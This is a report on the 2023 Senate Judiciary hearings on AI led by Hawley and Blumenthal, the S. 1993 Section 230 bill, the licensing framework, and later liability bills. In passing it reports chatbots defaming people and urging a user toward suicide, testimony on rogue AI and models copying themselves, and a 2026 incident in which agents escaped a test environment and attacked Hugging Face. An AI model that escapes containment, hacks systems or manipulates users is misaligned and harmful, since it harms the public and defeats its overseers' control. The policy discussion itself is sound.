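# Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2023 Senate Hearings on AI and Their Licensing Framework

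## The three hearings of 2023 and what Hawley asked in them

In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held three hearings on how the United States should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Both knew consumer cases from serving as attorneys general of their states. Together they produced a bill to deny AI companies a legal immunity that websites have, and a one-page framework for federal regulation. The framework would require licences and audits for AI and create an independent federal office to oversee it (Kang, 2023, *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*).

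The sudden popularity of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request, prompted the hearings. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Blumenthal opened the first hearing with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

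The main events of the year were these:

- 16 May: first hearing, with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.
- 14 June: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act.
- 25 July: second hearing, with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.
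- 8 September: the two senators publish their framework.
- 12 September: third hearing, on turning the framework into law.
- 13 December: Hawley asks the Senate to pass the June bill, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocks it.

A subcommittee can question witnesses under oath and publish their testimony, and its members can draft bills from what they learn, but it cannot make law or choose which bills it receives. A bill needs a majority in both the Senate and the House, and party leaders largely decide what comes to a vote. Hawley told a reporter in June that any AI legislation would have to pass through the Judiciary Committee and his own subcommittee, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). A week later the Senate sent his bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, as ProPublica's *S.1993* shows. In December he tried to bring it straight to the floor by unanimous consent,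 a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported. The following April Hawley was still criticising Senate leaders for keeping AI bills off the floor, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024).

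### The lesson of social media

Senators of both parties came to the hearings with a shared regret about Section 230, a 1996 law that generally frees online services from liability for content that someone else provides. In May, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the rule to being able to sue a person who slanders you on a billboard but not the company that owns the billboard. He thought the rule had come to prevent a mother from suing a company even if she had told it three times that other users of its app were bullying her child, the company never answered, and the child committed suicide.

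That mother has no way to sue. A private right of action lets the person harmed sue, as well as the government. Without one, a law protects people only when officials decide to enforce it. The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence* (2023) noted that letting people sue had been Hawley's usual answer on technology since he entered the Senate in 2019.

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it is meant to supervise. Marcus described one way this occurs, in which rules become so burdensome that only large companies can comply, and small competitors drop out while little else changes. Blumenthal wanted an agency but conceded in July that many agencies end up captive. As a check on them, he recommended also giving people a private right of action, which would let them sue.

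The senators drew somewhat different lessons from Congress's failure on social media. Blumenthal and Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, blamed delay. Durbin said Congress had given a young industry room to grow, and he was not happy with the result. Hawley put more weight on the companies' power. He argued in July that the companies now building AI were largely the ones that had built social media, and that in his time in the Senate he had seen plenty of talk about them but no meaningful bill on the floor. Axios pointed out that bills to let users sue, require consent for the use of personal data and set age limits had all failed under heavy lobbying, and Hawley expected the same resistance again. If he was right, acting early would help only if Congress moved before the companies had organised against it.

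Altman resisted the comparison. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that people use ChatGPT on their own to make content, which may or may not then spread through social media. That distinction is fair when the worry is a false post about a polling place, but it is a weaker answer to Hawley, whose questions in May were mostly about how a model might affect the person using it.

### Hawley's account of the harms

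Hawley began by asking whether generative AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power among ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, a great technical achievement whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended partly on what Congress and the public did next. Altman said he thought this could be "a printing press moment".

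The first danger Hawley examined in detail was to elections. He cited a recent paper by Chu, Andreas, Ansolabehere and Roy on language models, the systems that underlie chatbots. The researchers adapted a model to the media a particular group consumes, then used it to predict the group's answers to survey questions. Hawley called its accuracy remarkable. He worried that a campaign, a company or a foreign government could use such a model to forecast opinion before anyone takes a poll, test messages against the forecast, and keep whichever ones produce the behaviour it wants. He recalled earlier testimony to the committee that the ranking of Google search results can sway undecided voters in the last days of an election, and thought the new tools far more powerful.

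A model that predicts opinions cannot necessarily change them, which leaves a gap in this argument. Marcus supplied some of the missing evidence by citing an unpublished experiment, which found that people's views shifted after they worked with an opinionated language model. He added that neither the company nor the user might notice the shift. The direction of the shift would depend on the training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-4, then its newest model. Altman named manipulation and one-to-one disinformation among his greatest concerns and favoured a rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI. But he also expected the public to adapt, as it had learned to distrust doctored photographs.

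Hawley also asked about the use of AI to capture attention. Social media companies hold enormous amounts of personal data and make money by keeping people on the screen. He suggested that a model trained on that data could predict what would catch each person's attention and target them individually. Altman agreed that this was a concern but said it did not describe OpenAI, which sold subscriptions and was so short of chips that it would be glad if people used its products less. Marcus thought someone would certainly develop finely targeted advertising. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman said he "wouldn't say never", which left the company free to change the business model he had cited to reassure Hawley.

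Near the end of the hearing, Hawley read out a list of harms he had been keeping: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinion and the possible degradation of free elections. On jobs, he said he believed IBM had announced that it might lay off 7,800 people, a third of its non-consumer-facing staff, because of AI. Montgomery did not address the figure. She had said earlier that AI would change every job, creating some and ending others.

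Hawley thought AI could do everything on the list "even in its current form". The list did not include human extinction, although Blumenthal had quoted Altman that morning describing superhuman machines as a threat to humanity's existence. Hawley was mainly concerned with what large companies would do to citizens with tools they already had.

### The question of a pause

After reading his list, Hawley asked whether AI development should pause, saying that about 1,000 technology leaders, from Elon Musk to the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, had called for a six-month moratorium. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that some 27,000 people had now signed it and that it asked for a halt only to systems more advanced than GPT-4, while encouraging research on safe and trustworthy AI. Pressed for his own opinion, Marcus said he would hold back release instead of research.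 He objected to companies releasing a product to 100 million people without outside review, and wanted them to make a good case for its safety first. He said a release to one million or ten million people would reveal many of the problems while there was still time to fix them.

Altman thought the letter asked for the wrong thing. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. In his view, the important things were audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. When a six-month pause ended, he said, everyone would still have to ask, "Do we pause for another six?" He acknowledged that OpenAI might one day find something it did not understand and need to stop.

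Montgomery preferred to spend the time on ethics and responsible technology. Hawley asked whether a pause would help with that, and she said she was unsure how practical a pause would be.

The two Democrats who spoke next were blunter. Blumenthal said that foreign adversaries would keep developing AI and that a flat stop amounted to sticking one's head in the sand. Booker said that no existing body could enforce a pause and that nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed and explained that he had signed mainly to draw attention to the problem. Hawley never endorsed a moratorium. He took up the word "practical" and moved to his preferred remedy, letting people sue.

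On 7 June Hawley published five principles for legislation, which Axios listed: a right to sue over harm from AI models, heavy fines for collecting sensitive personal data without consent, limits on offering AI to children, a ban on AI trade with China, and licences for anyone creating generative AI models. None dealt with jobs, the first harm on his list in May, and they covered elections only to the extent that a harmed person might sue. He returned to work and wages at the next hearing.

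### The July hearing

Five senators attended the hearing on 25 July, down from thirteen in May, but the testimony was much more alarming. A few days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable, and he wanted the hearing to lay the groundwork for a law. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), contains three separate warnings.

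Amodei warned about biological weapons. Making one involves some steps that nobody can learn from Google or a textbook, and the scarcity of that expertise helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing how much of it AI could supply. The models of the day filled in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extending the trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He acknowledged that this was an extrapolation, but his own company was building such models. He recommended securing the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, and requiring every new model to pass safety tests before release. He also recommended public funding for the science of testing, because he feared that regulation would otherwise become "a rubber stamp".

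Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal whose research helped make modern AI possible, warned that people could lose control of AI. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within a few years or decades. He asked governments to look at four things: who has access to a powerful system, whether its aims match human values, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He favoured licences, independent audits and liability. He also wanted secure laboratories in several allied countries to develop defences against a rogue AI, so that the work could survive if one government stopped being democratic. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He did not tell the senators how he reached that number, and it is best read as a statement of how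 much he thought rules could achieve.

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, thought the central difficulty was that engineers give machines goals that turn out to be wrong. Social media systems designed to maximise clicks learned to manipulate their users. With language models, the engineers do not even know what the goals are. Russell proposed a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. His most developed idea was compulsory recall. If a model broke a rule, say by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, the government would order it off the market until the company could show that the model would never do so again. A company that did not understand its model could not show this and might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason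 to find out how the model worked. Russell estimated that $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, far more than any agency could spend, and he saw recall as a way to direct some of that money towards safety.

All three were uneasy about the open release of the most powerful models, which lets anyone download and modify them. Amodei explained that a company that keeps control of a model can monitor how people use it, change it or cut off a user, but can do none of these things after an open release. He thought the open models available then carried fairly limited risk, but he worried about later ones.

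Hawley asked about ownership, supply and labour. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published afterwards by his office, highlights the same three subjects. He began with Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic, for a stake of at least 10 per cent. Amodei said that this sounded broadly right, that Google controlled no board seats, and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei replied that this was not happening at present and that he could not speak for the future. He described how Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, including one against misinformation. Hawley responded with what was probably his best point of the day, that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology,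 and that a company funded by advertising would see nothing wrong in holding people's attention for as long as it could.

Hawley asked what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Russell said the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble". As he understood it, there were plans to sabotage TSMC's plants in an invasion, which would stop China from using them but also leave everyone else without the chips. Amodei said that moving production to America would probably take five to seven years, while he expected the dangerous biological capabilities in two or three. Hawley concluded that the United States should reduce its dependence on China wherever it could in the supply chain.

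Hawley raised the subject of labour by citing a report in that day's *Wall Street Journal* that contractors in Kenya had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI before ChatGPT's release. They earned an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. OpenAI said it had believed they were getting more than $12. Hawley called this an old story of companies sending work abroad, mistreating the people who do it and pleading ignorance. Amodei replied that Anthropic used one copy of its model to help train another, which reduced the need for such work. He recalled that more than 75 per cent of its contractors' workers were in the United States and Canada.

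Hawley also asked each witness what Congress should do first. Russell said that an agency was unavoidable because AI might one day produce most of the country's economic output, and he repeated his case for recall. Bengio asked for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones more power, as long as testing was mandatory by 2025 or 2026.

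## Letting people sue: Hawley's first answer and the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

After the witnesses at the May hearing showed little enthusiasm for a pause, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Other senators had spent much of the morning discussing a new agency, but he doubted that one would stay independent of the companies it oversaw. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he wanted Congress to create a federal right of action for anyone harmed by generative AI, including people who had received false medical or election information, and to allow class actions.

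The proposal has several advantages. Courts already take evidence and award damages. An agency has to notice a harm and decide to act on it, whereas a lawsuit starts with the person who was harmed, which is why Hawley compared his idea to crowdsourcing. The prospect of paying damages can also give a company that has not been sued a reason to look for mistakes before release. Hawley asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Class actions matter to that threat because one person's loss from a bad chatbot answer may be too small to interest a lawyer, but a suit over the combined losses of a million users could change what a company builds.

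Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but he thought Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and work too slowly, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley jokingly asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. But Congress would have to pass a new right to sue before anyone could use it. Hawley's stronger argument was that the threat of litigation is itself powerful.

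Marcus also saw gaps in the law. How copyright law applied to AI was unsettled, and existing law could deal with a single false statement but not with billions of them from a foreign government. A broad new statute could close some of these gaps. It would do less about a foreign government's false statements, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who can show a loss and a defendant within the court's reach. Several harms on Hawley's own list, including the degradation of elections, are also spread thinly across the public rather than falling on particular people.

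Suing also costs money, a problem Hawley himself raised early in 2024. According to his office's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*, he described the fear that someone could turn your photograph into a fake that ruins your reputation, and said that most people cannot afford to sue. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings help, but only when the likely winnings are large.

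The proposal puzzled Altman, who asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that no federal law guaranteed that an injured person could sue. A lawsuit can fail because the person has no claim, meaning no legal ground for demanding damages, or because the company defeats a good claim with a defence such as Section 230. Hawley proposed a new claim in May, but the bill he introduced in June dealt only with the defence.

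### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words

The main immunity in Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", such as a user who posts on a forum. When a chatbot composes an answer, it is less obvious who provided the information.

Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection and that he did not think the law was the right framework. Durbin reminded him that he had said much the same on a podcast. Altman did not know what should replace it, but thought responsibility should be shared among the company that makes a tool, the businesses that build on it and the users. Marcus distinguished between reproducing content and generating it, which suggests that Section 230 does not cover chatbots, but he later told Hawley that nobody really knew. Hawley thought Congress could easily settle the matter, and Marcus agreed that doing so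 would be "an important start". Altman's answer left the question open, since another company could still raise the defence.

Carson (2026) argued against immunity in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, which he gave to the Senate Commerce Committee on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He held the company largely responsible for a model's output because, although the user supplies a prompt, the company chooses the training data, tunes the model and decides how to deploy it. Carson thought the text of the law was plain, but he still wanted Congress to spell it out because courts had stretched Section 230 before. Distributors such as bookshops were once liable if they knowingly kept carrying harmful material, but in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected online services even when they knew about such material.

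On the other side, Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, compared ChatGPT's answers to the snippets that Google shows under its search results. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, they noted that courts had protected these snippets because they derive from other people's pages, and argued that ChatGPT's answers derive from other people's text in a similar way. The comparison works best for accurate summaries of a source and badly for false statements that the chatbot made up, because no third party provided them.

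Hawley and Blumenthal were inconsistent about whether existing law gave AI companies immunity. In their June press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they wrote that the bill would "clarify" that the immunity does not apply to generative AI, but also that it "strips immunity" from AI companies. These descriptions conflict because Congress can only strip companies of an immunity they already have. They are consistent only if the bill was a hedge, which would confirm the law if courts were going to deny immunity anyway and change it if they were not.

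### The text of S. 1993

The Senate bill, S. 1993, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, is barely a page long. It adds one exception and one definition to Section 230.

Under the exception, Section 230 would no longer limit a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service". This covers a company that provides an AI tool to its users or uses AI for its own purposes, such as checking posts. It does not cover AI that a user ran somewhere else, because the use or provision must be by the service. The word "involves" is broad, because it does not require the AI to have caused the harm or written the unlawful part.

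The exception applies to both federal and state law. Section 230 already allows federal criminal prosecutions, so the main effect would be to allow more private lawsuits and state prosecutions. The exception applies only to companies, so the bill would not change Section 230's protection for users who pass on other people's content.

The definition covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A system with that capability qualifies regardless of what it did in the case at hand. The drafting is careless, because the "and," taken literally, would limit the definition to systems that can produce every kind of media listed. That would exclude a text-only chatbot, which the senators plainly did not intend.

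The bill would leave intact subsection (c)(2)(A) of Section 230, which protects a service that removes material it considers objectionable, provided it acts voluntarily and in good faith.

The bill does not create a right to sue. Plaintiffs would have to bring an existing claim, such as defamation or negligence, and prove it in the usual way. The bill contains no duty of care, schedule of damages or rule on class actions. According to the press release, it would "empower" injured Americans to sue, but that would be true only of people whose claims Section 230 was blocking. Hawley described the bill more accurately on the Senate floor in December, when he said it would make the companies liable like any other company, according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

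### Three cases

At the May hearing, Marcus described a real case in which a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Under S. 1993, the company behind the chatbot could not use Section 230 as a defence if the professor sued, but he would still have to prove defamation.

Winning a suit against an AI company can be hard. In June 2023 a radio host named Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) ruled for the company. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any loss. Because her ruling did not rely on Section 230, S. 1993 would not have helped him.

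Next, suppose that a user posts an AI-written libel on a social network. The network would normally keep its immunity if the user wrote the post with another company's chatbot, but could lose it if the user wrote it with the network's own tool. The network often could not tell which tool was used, because the posts might be identical and people save and copy what a tool produces. Carson's reading of the present law avoids this difficulty. A company would answer for what its model writes, but might still have immunity when it only hosts what users post, including material they made with AI.

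The hardest case for the bill is a small tool built into a larger service. If a user posts a libel in Spanish and the platform's AI translates it into English, the AI has generated new text, but every accusation in it came from the user. If the AI had added an accusation, it would be fair to hold the platform responsible for it. The bill does not distinguish between the two cases, because both involve the use of generative AI.

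R Street Institute's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* contains similar examples: a blackmailer who retouches a photograph in Photoshop, a writer who has Grammarly polish a lie about Taylor Swift, and phones whose cameras use AI in every picture. These examples show how broad the bill's wording is, but the think tank repeatedly confused losing an immunity with losing a case. It claimed, for instance, that Google would be liable for tax fraud if its model corrected the grammar in a dishonest return, even if Google did not know the return was false. Fraud generally requires knowledge, and S. 1993 would not have changed that, though it would have removed one quick way for Google to get a case dismissed.

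### The objections and the vote in December

The bill's critics saw the quick dismissal of lawsuits as a large part of Section 230's purpose. In December 2023 TechFreedom, a technology policy group, organised a letter to the Senate's leaders. The signers ranged from civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation to free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI puts all user generated content at risk* also names the Association of Research Libraries and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.

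The letter, available as R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), warned that a plaintiff would only have to allege plausibly that generative AI was involved in a post, and the company would face a long, costly lawsuit or pay to settle a weak one. The signers thought the bill's definition of generative AI could cover autocomplete and perhaps even spellcheckers. They also warned that, because many services use AI to recommend and moderate posts, nearly any website could become liable for nearly everything on it.

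That is the worst case. Many recommendation systems cannot generate new media, and a court might decide that sorting posts with AI is too remote from a libel to count as the conduct behind the claim. But a company would have to go to court to find out, and companies were already starting to use large language models for this work. OpenAI, for example, had started using GPT-4 to help write and test moderation policies.

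The letter's point about state law is stronger. A bill in the Texas legislature in March 2023 would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs, and would have allowed suits against online services that gave Texans access to such material. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement against services that merely hosted it. Under S. 1993, a service that offered its users generative AI might have lost that protection. Hawley had presented S. 1993 as a way for injured people to sue large companies, but it would also have helped state officials act against speech they disliked.

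The signers also noticed that S. 1993 would treat a user who tricks ChatGPT into producing a libel and then reposts it better than it would treat OpenAI. If Section 230 covers AI output at all, the bill would remove OpenAI's protection but leave the user's in place. A committee could easily have fixed this drafting fault by limiting the bill to cases where the company's AI had contributed the unlawful content. No committee took the bill up before Hawley brought it to the floor.

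When Hawley asked for unanimous consent on 13 December, Ted Cruz objected. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate had sent the bill. He first said that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or amended it, according to the transcript in *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, an article hostile to the bill on the technology site Techdirt. He then raised competition, saying that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times as much as into Chinese ones. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but thought that simply repealing it would make companies remove more speech. He preferred to take immunity away from companies that censor their users.

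Hawley told the Senate about a chatbot that had asked a man why he had not killed himself sooner, and said that the man then killed himself. He wanted parents to be able to sue AI companies just as they could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder. He reminded Cruz that Cruz had once said the best remedy for social media might be to let people have their day in court, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that he still supported using liability against large technology companies, but in "a focused and targeted way", and that he did not want trial lawyers suing every AI company in the country.

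Hawley was right that Cruz had been inconsistent, but Hawley's own examples did not fit his bill very well. He also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Techdirt asked what the journalist could have sued for. He probably had no claim, so removing a defence, as S. 1993 would have done, would not have helped him.

### Suits and bills since then

The bill never became law, and *General AI Communications Act Immunity* (2023), its entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. People sued AI companies without it, including Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The company had argued that the First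 Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026.

Garcia's case lasted about 15 months, and Walters waited almost two years for his ruling. Both took far less time than the decade Marcus had feared, but Garcia's case ended in a settlement, which does not tell other companies what the law requires. Neither court based its ruling on Section 230. In March 2026, speaking to a committee that Cruz now chaired, Carson was still urging Congress to decide whether Section 230 covers AI before the lower courts extended the immunity to it.

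Carson saw a greater danger in proposals for Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Most people who sue an AI company rely on state law, including the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. If Congress displaced that law, people would lose their claims, and removing the Section 230 defence would not help them. Carson argued that any law overriding state law should come with a real federal framework, which he suggested could include compulsory liability insurance priced by each system's capability and risk.

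Hawley's later bills did more than remove a defence. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced one that would let people sue AI companies for using their personal data or creative works without consent, as Shein (2025) reported in *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Lets Americans Sue AI Firms Over Data*. This addressed one of the gaps Marcus had pointed out. Hawley then introduced the AI LEAD Act with Durbin, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. A product claim is about whether a company designed something safely and warned of its dangers, which suits a case like Garcia's much better than defamation does. It also focuses on the choices a company makes before release, as Hawley had wanted in May 2023.

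By 2026 Hawley had moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after getting out of a test environment. Hawley held a hearing on such attacks on 30 September, in a homeland security subcommittee he chaired. He had invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported Hawley's argument that agents are products and that a company that recklessly makes one should pay if the agent shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room.

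Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act the same week. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, anyone who recklessly deployed an agent that hacked a computer would face civil and criminal liability. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

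This is much closer to the focused liability that Cruz had asked for in 2023, because it covers one kind of harm and specifies what companies must do to avoid liability. Law professor Paul Ohm explained at the hearing that existing criminal law might fall short because prosecutors often have to prove intent, and an agent may break into a computer without anyone intending it to. He had more faith in the civil courts and thought ordinary negligence law was flexible enough to cover AI companies. Altman had told Hawley roughly the same thing three years earlier.

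Ohm nevertheless wanted Congress to go further. He proposed letting victims of an agent's attack sue under the hacking law and making companies strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless, which would spare plaintiffs an expensive argument about what happened inside a laboratory. However, careful companies would also have to pay damages.

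Two other Republicans on the subcommittee, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, spoke mainly about keeping ahead of China, as Cruz had. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a House bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

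## Licensing powerful models: the May witnesses and the September framework

A licensing regime requires a company to satisfy the government before it releases a model, whereas a lawsuit for damages can begin only after someone has been hurt. The company can also lose its licence after release. In May 2023 the idea had support from senators of both parties and from Sam Altman, whose company would need the licences. Senator Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing.

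### The case for licences in May

Graham compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear plant because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and governs how companies build them. He wanted an AI agency that was "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create", and that could issue licences and take them away. Altman agreed. Losing a licence could end a company's whole business, which few damages awards threaten to do, so the company would have good reason to be careful.

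Graham treated lawsuits and standards as compatible. If a ladder breaks, he said, you can sue the company that made it, but there are also standards for making ladders. Standards can also help the person who sues, because carelessness is easier to show when the company broke a published rule.

The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. A reactor stays where it was built, but a trained model is a set of numbers that can be copied. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the subcommittee in September that even very large models would fit on a big USB drive. Engineers also know a good deal about how reactors fail, whereas in 2023 there was no agreed test for showing that a model was safe.

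Altman's plan dealt with the lack of tests. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day, and Altman gave three answers. He would create an agency to license any project above a certain level of capability. He would write safety standards that included specific tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit the results. Without tests, a licence would be mostly paperwork, and the results would be less convincing if companies marked their own tests. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run such a system, Altman replied that he loved his current job.

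Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. She had brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, and Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images. Hirono pointed out that such a rule did not need licences. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems that might come as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking), not for what models could already do.

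It was reasonable to apply the strictest rules there, but licensing on those terms would have done little about the fraud, bad medical advice and election lies that took up most of the morning. It would also have placed few requirements on the products OpenAI was already selling.

Marcus wanted reviews to start sooner. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. An AI company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. This is more demanding than Altman's list of tests because reviewers could raise a danger that nobody had thought to list, but it also leaves more to their judgement.

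Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. It was a precursor of the agents that Hawley held a hearing on in 2026. Marcus thought an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a program. Someone outside OpenAI had built Auto-GPT as open-source software a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, so it is unclear who would have applied for the licence. Partly for such cases, Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and have the power to recall them.

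### The text of the framework

In September Senator Blumenthal's office published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page document in five parts. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections in his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023). He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Hawley also put his name to the framework, though in May he had doubted whether a new agency would stay independent of the industry.

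The first part would set up a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Two kinds of company would have to register: those developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and those developing models for high-risk situations, with facial recognition as the example. A licence would depend on the company giving the body information about its models and maintaining four programmes:

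- risk management, which usually means looking for ways a model could do harm and reducing them;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, or control over where data comes from and how the company uses it;
- reporting of adverse incidents, much as drug makers report side effects.

These duties require companies to have a procedure. Altman had proposed tests that a model must pass, and Marcus had proposed a safety case that reviewers could reject. The framework would require companies to test their models but sets no pass mark, so a company that tested thoroughly and got an alarming result could argue that it had met the condition.

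The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". The senators did not specify whether auditors could return once a company had its licence. They also left out the power of recall that Marcus had proposed and any explicit power to revoke a licence, which had appealed most to Graham. The word "maintaining" does imply, though, that a company could lose its licence if it dropped one of the four programmes.

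Blumenthal said in September that he and Hawley, as former state attorneys general, had a "deep and abiding affection" for the office's enforcement powers. Yet the framework provides only for "considering" whether to let state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the federal body. With that power, a state could act when the federal body was slow or friendly to the industry.

The body would also report on AI's development and economic effects, including those on jobs, but it would have no power to act on job losses. Blumenthal admitted at the September hearing that the framework did not deal directly with mass unemployment, his worst fear. Later that afternoon he described the framework as very much focused on the treatment of workers and on training, although its text does not mention training.

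Lastly, the body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to guard against capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. The senators did not specify the details of these rules, such as how long an official must wait before taking a job in the industry.

The second part, on liability, would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms that courts recognise. This came closer than the June bill to the new right to sue that Hawley had asked for in May. The framework would also clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Congress would directly ban three harms that had already appeared: sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

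Under the third part, Congress would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights.

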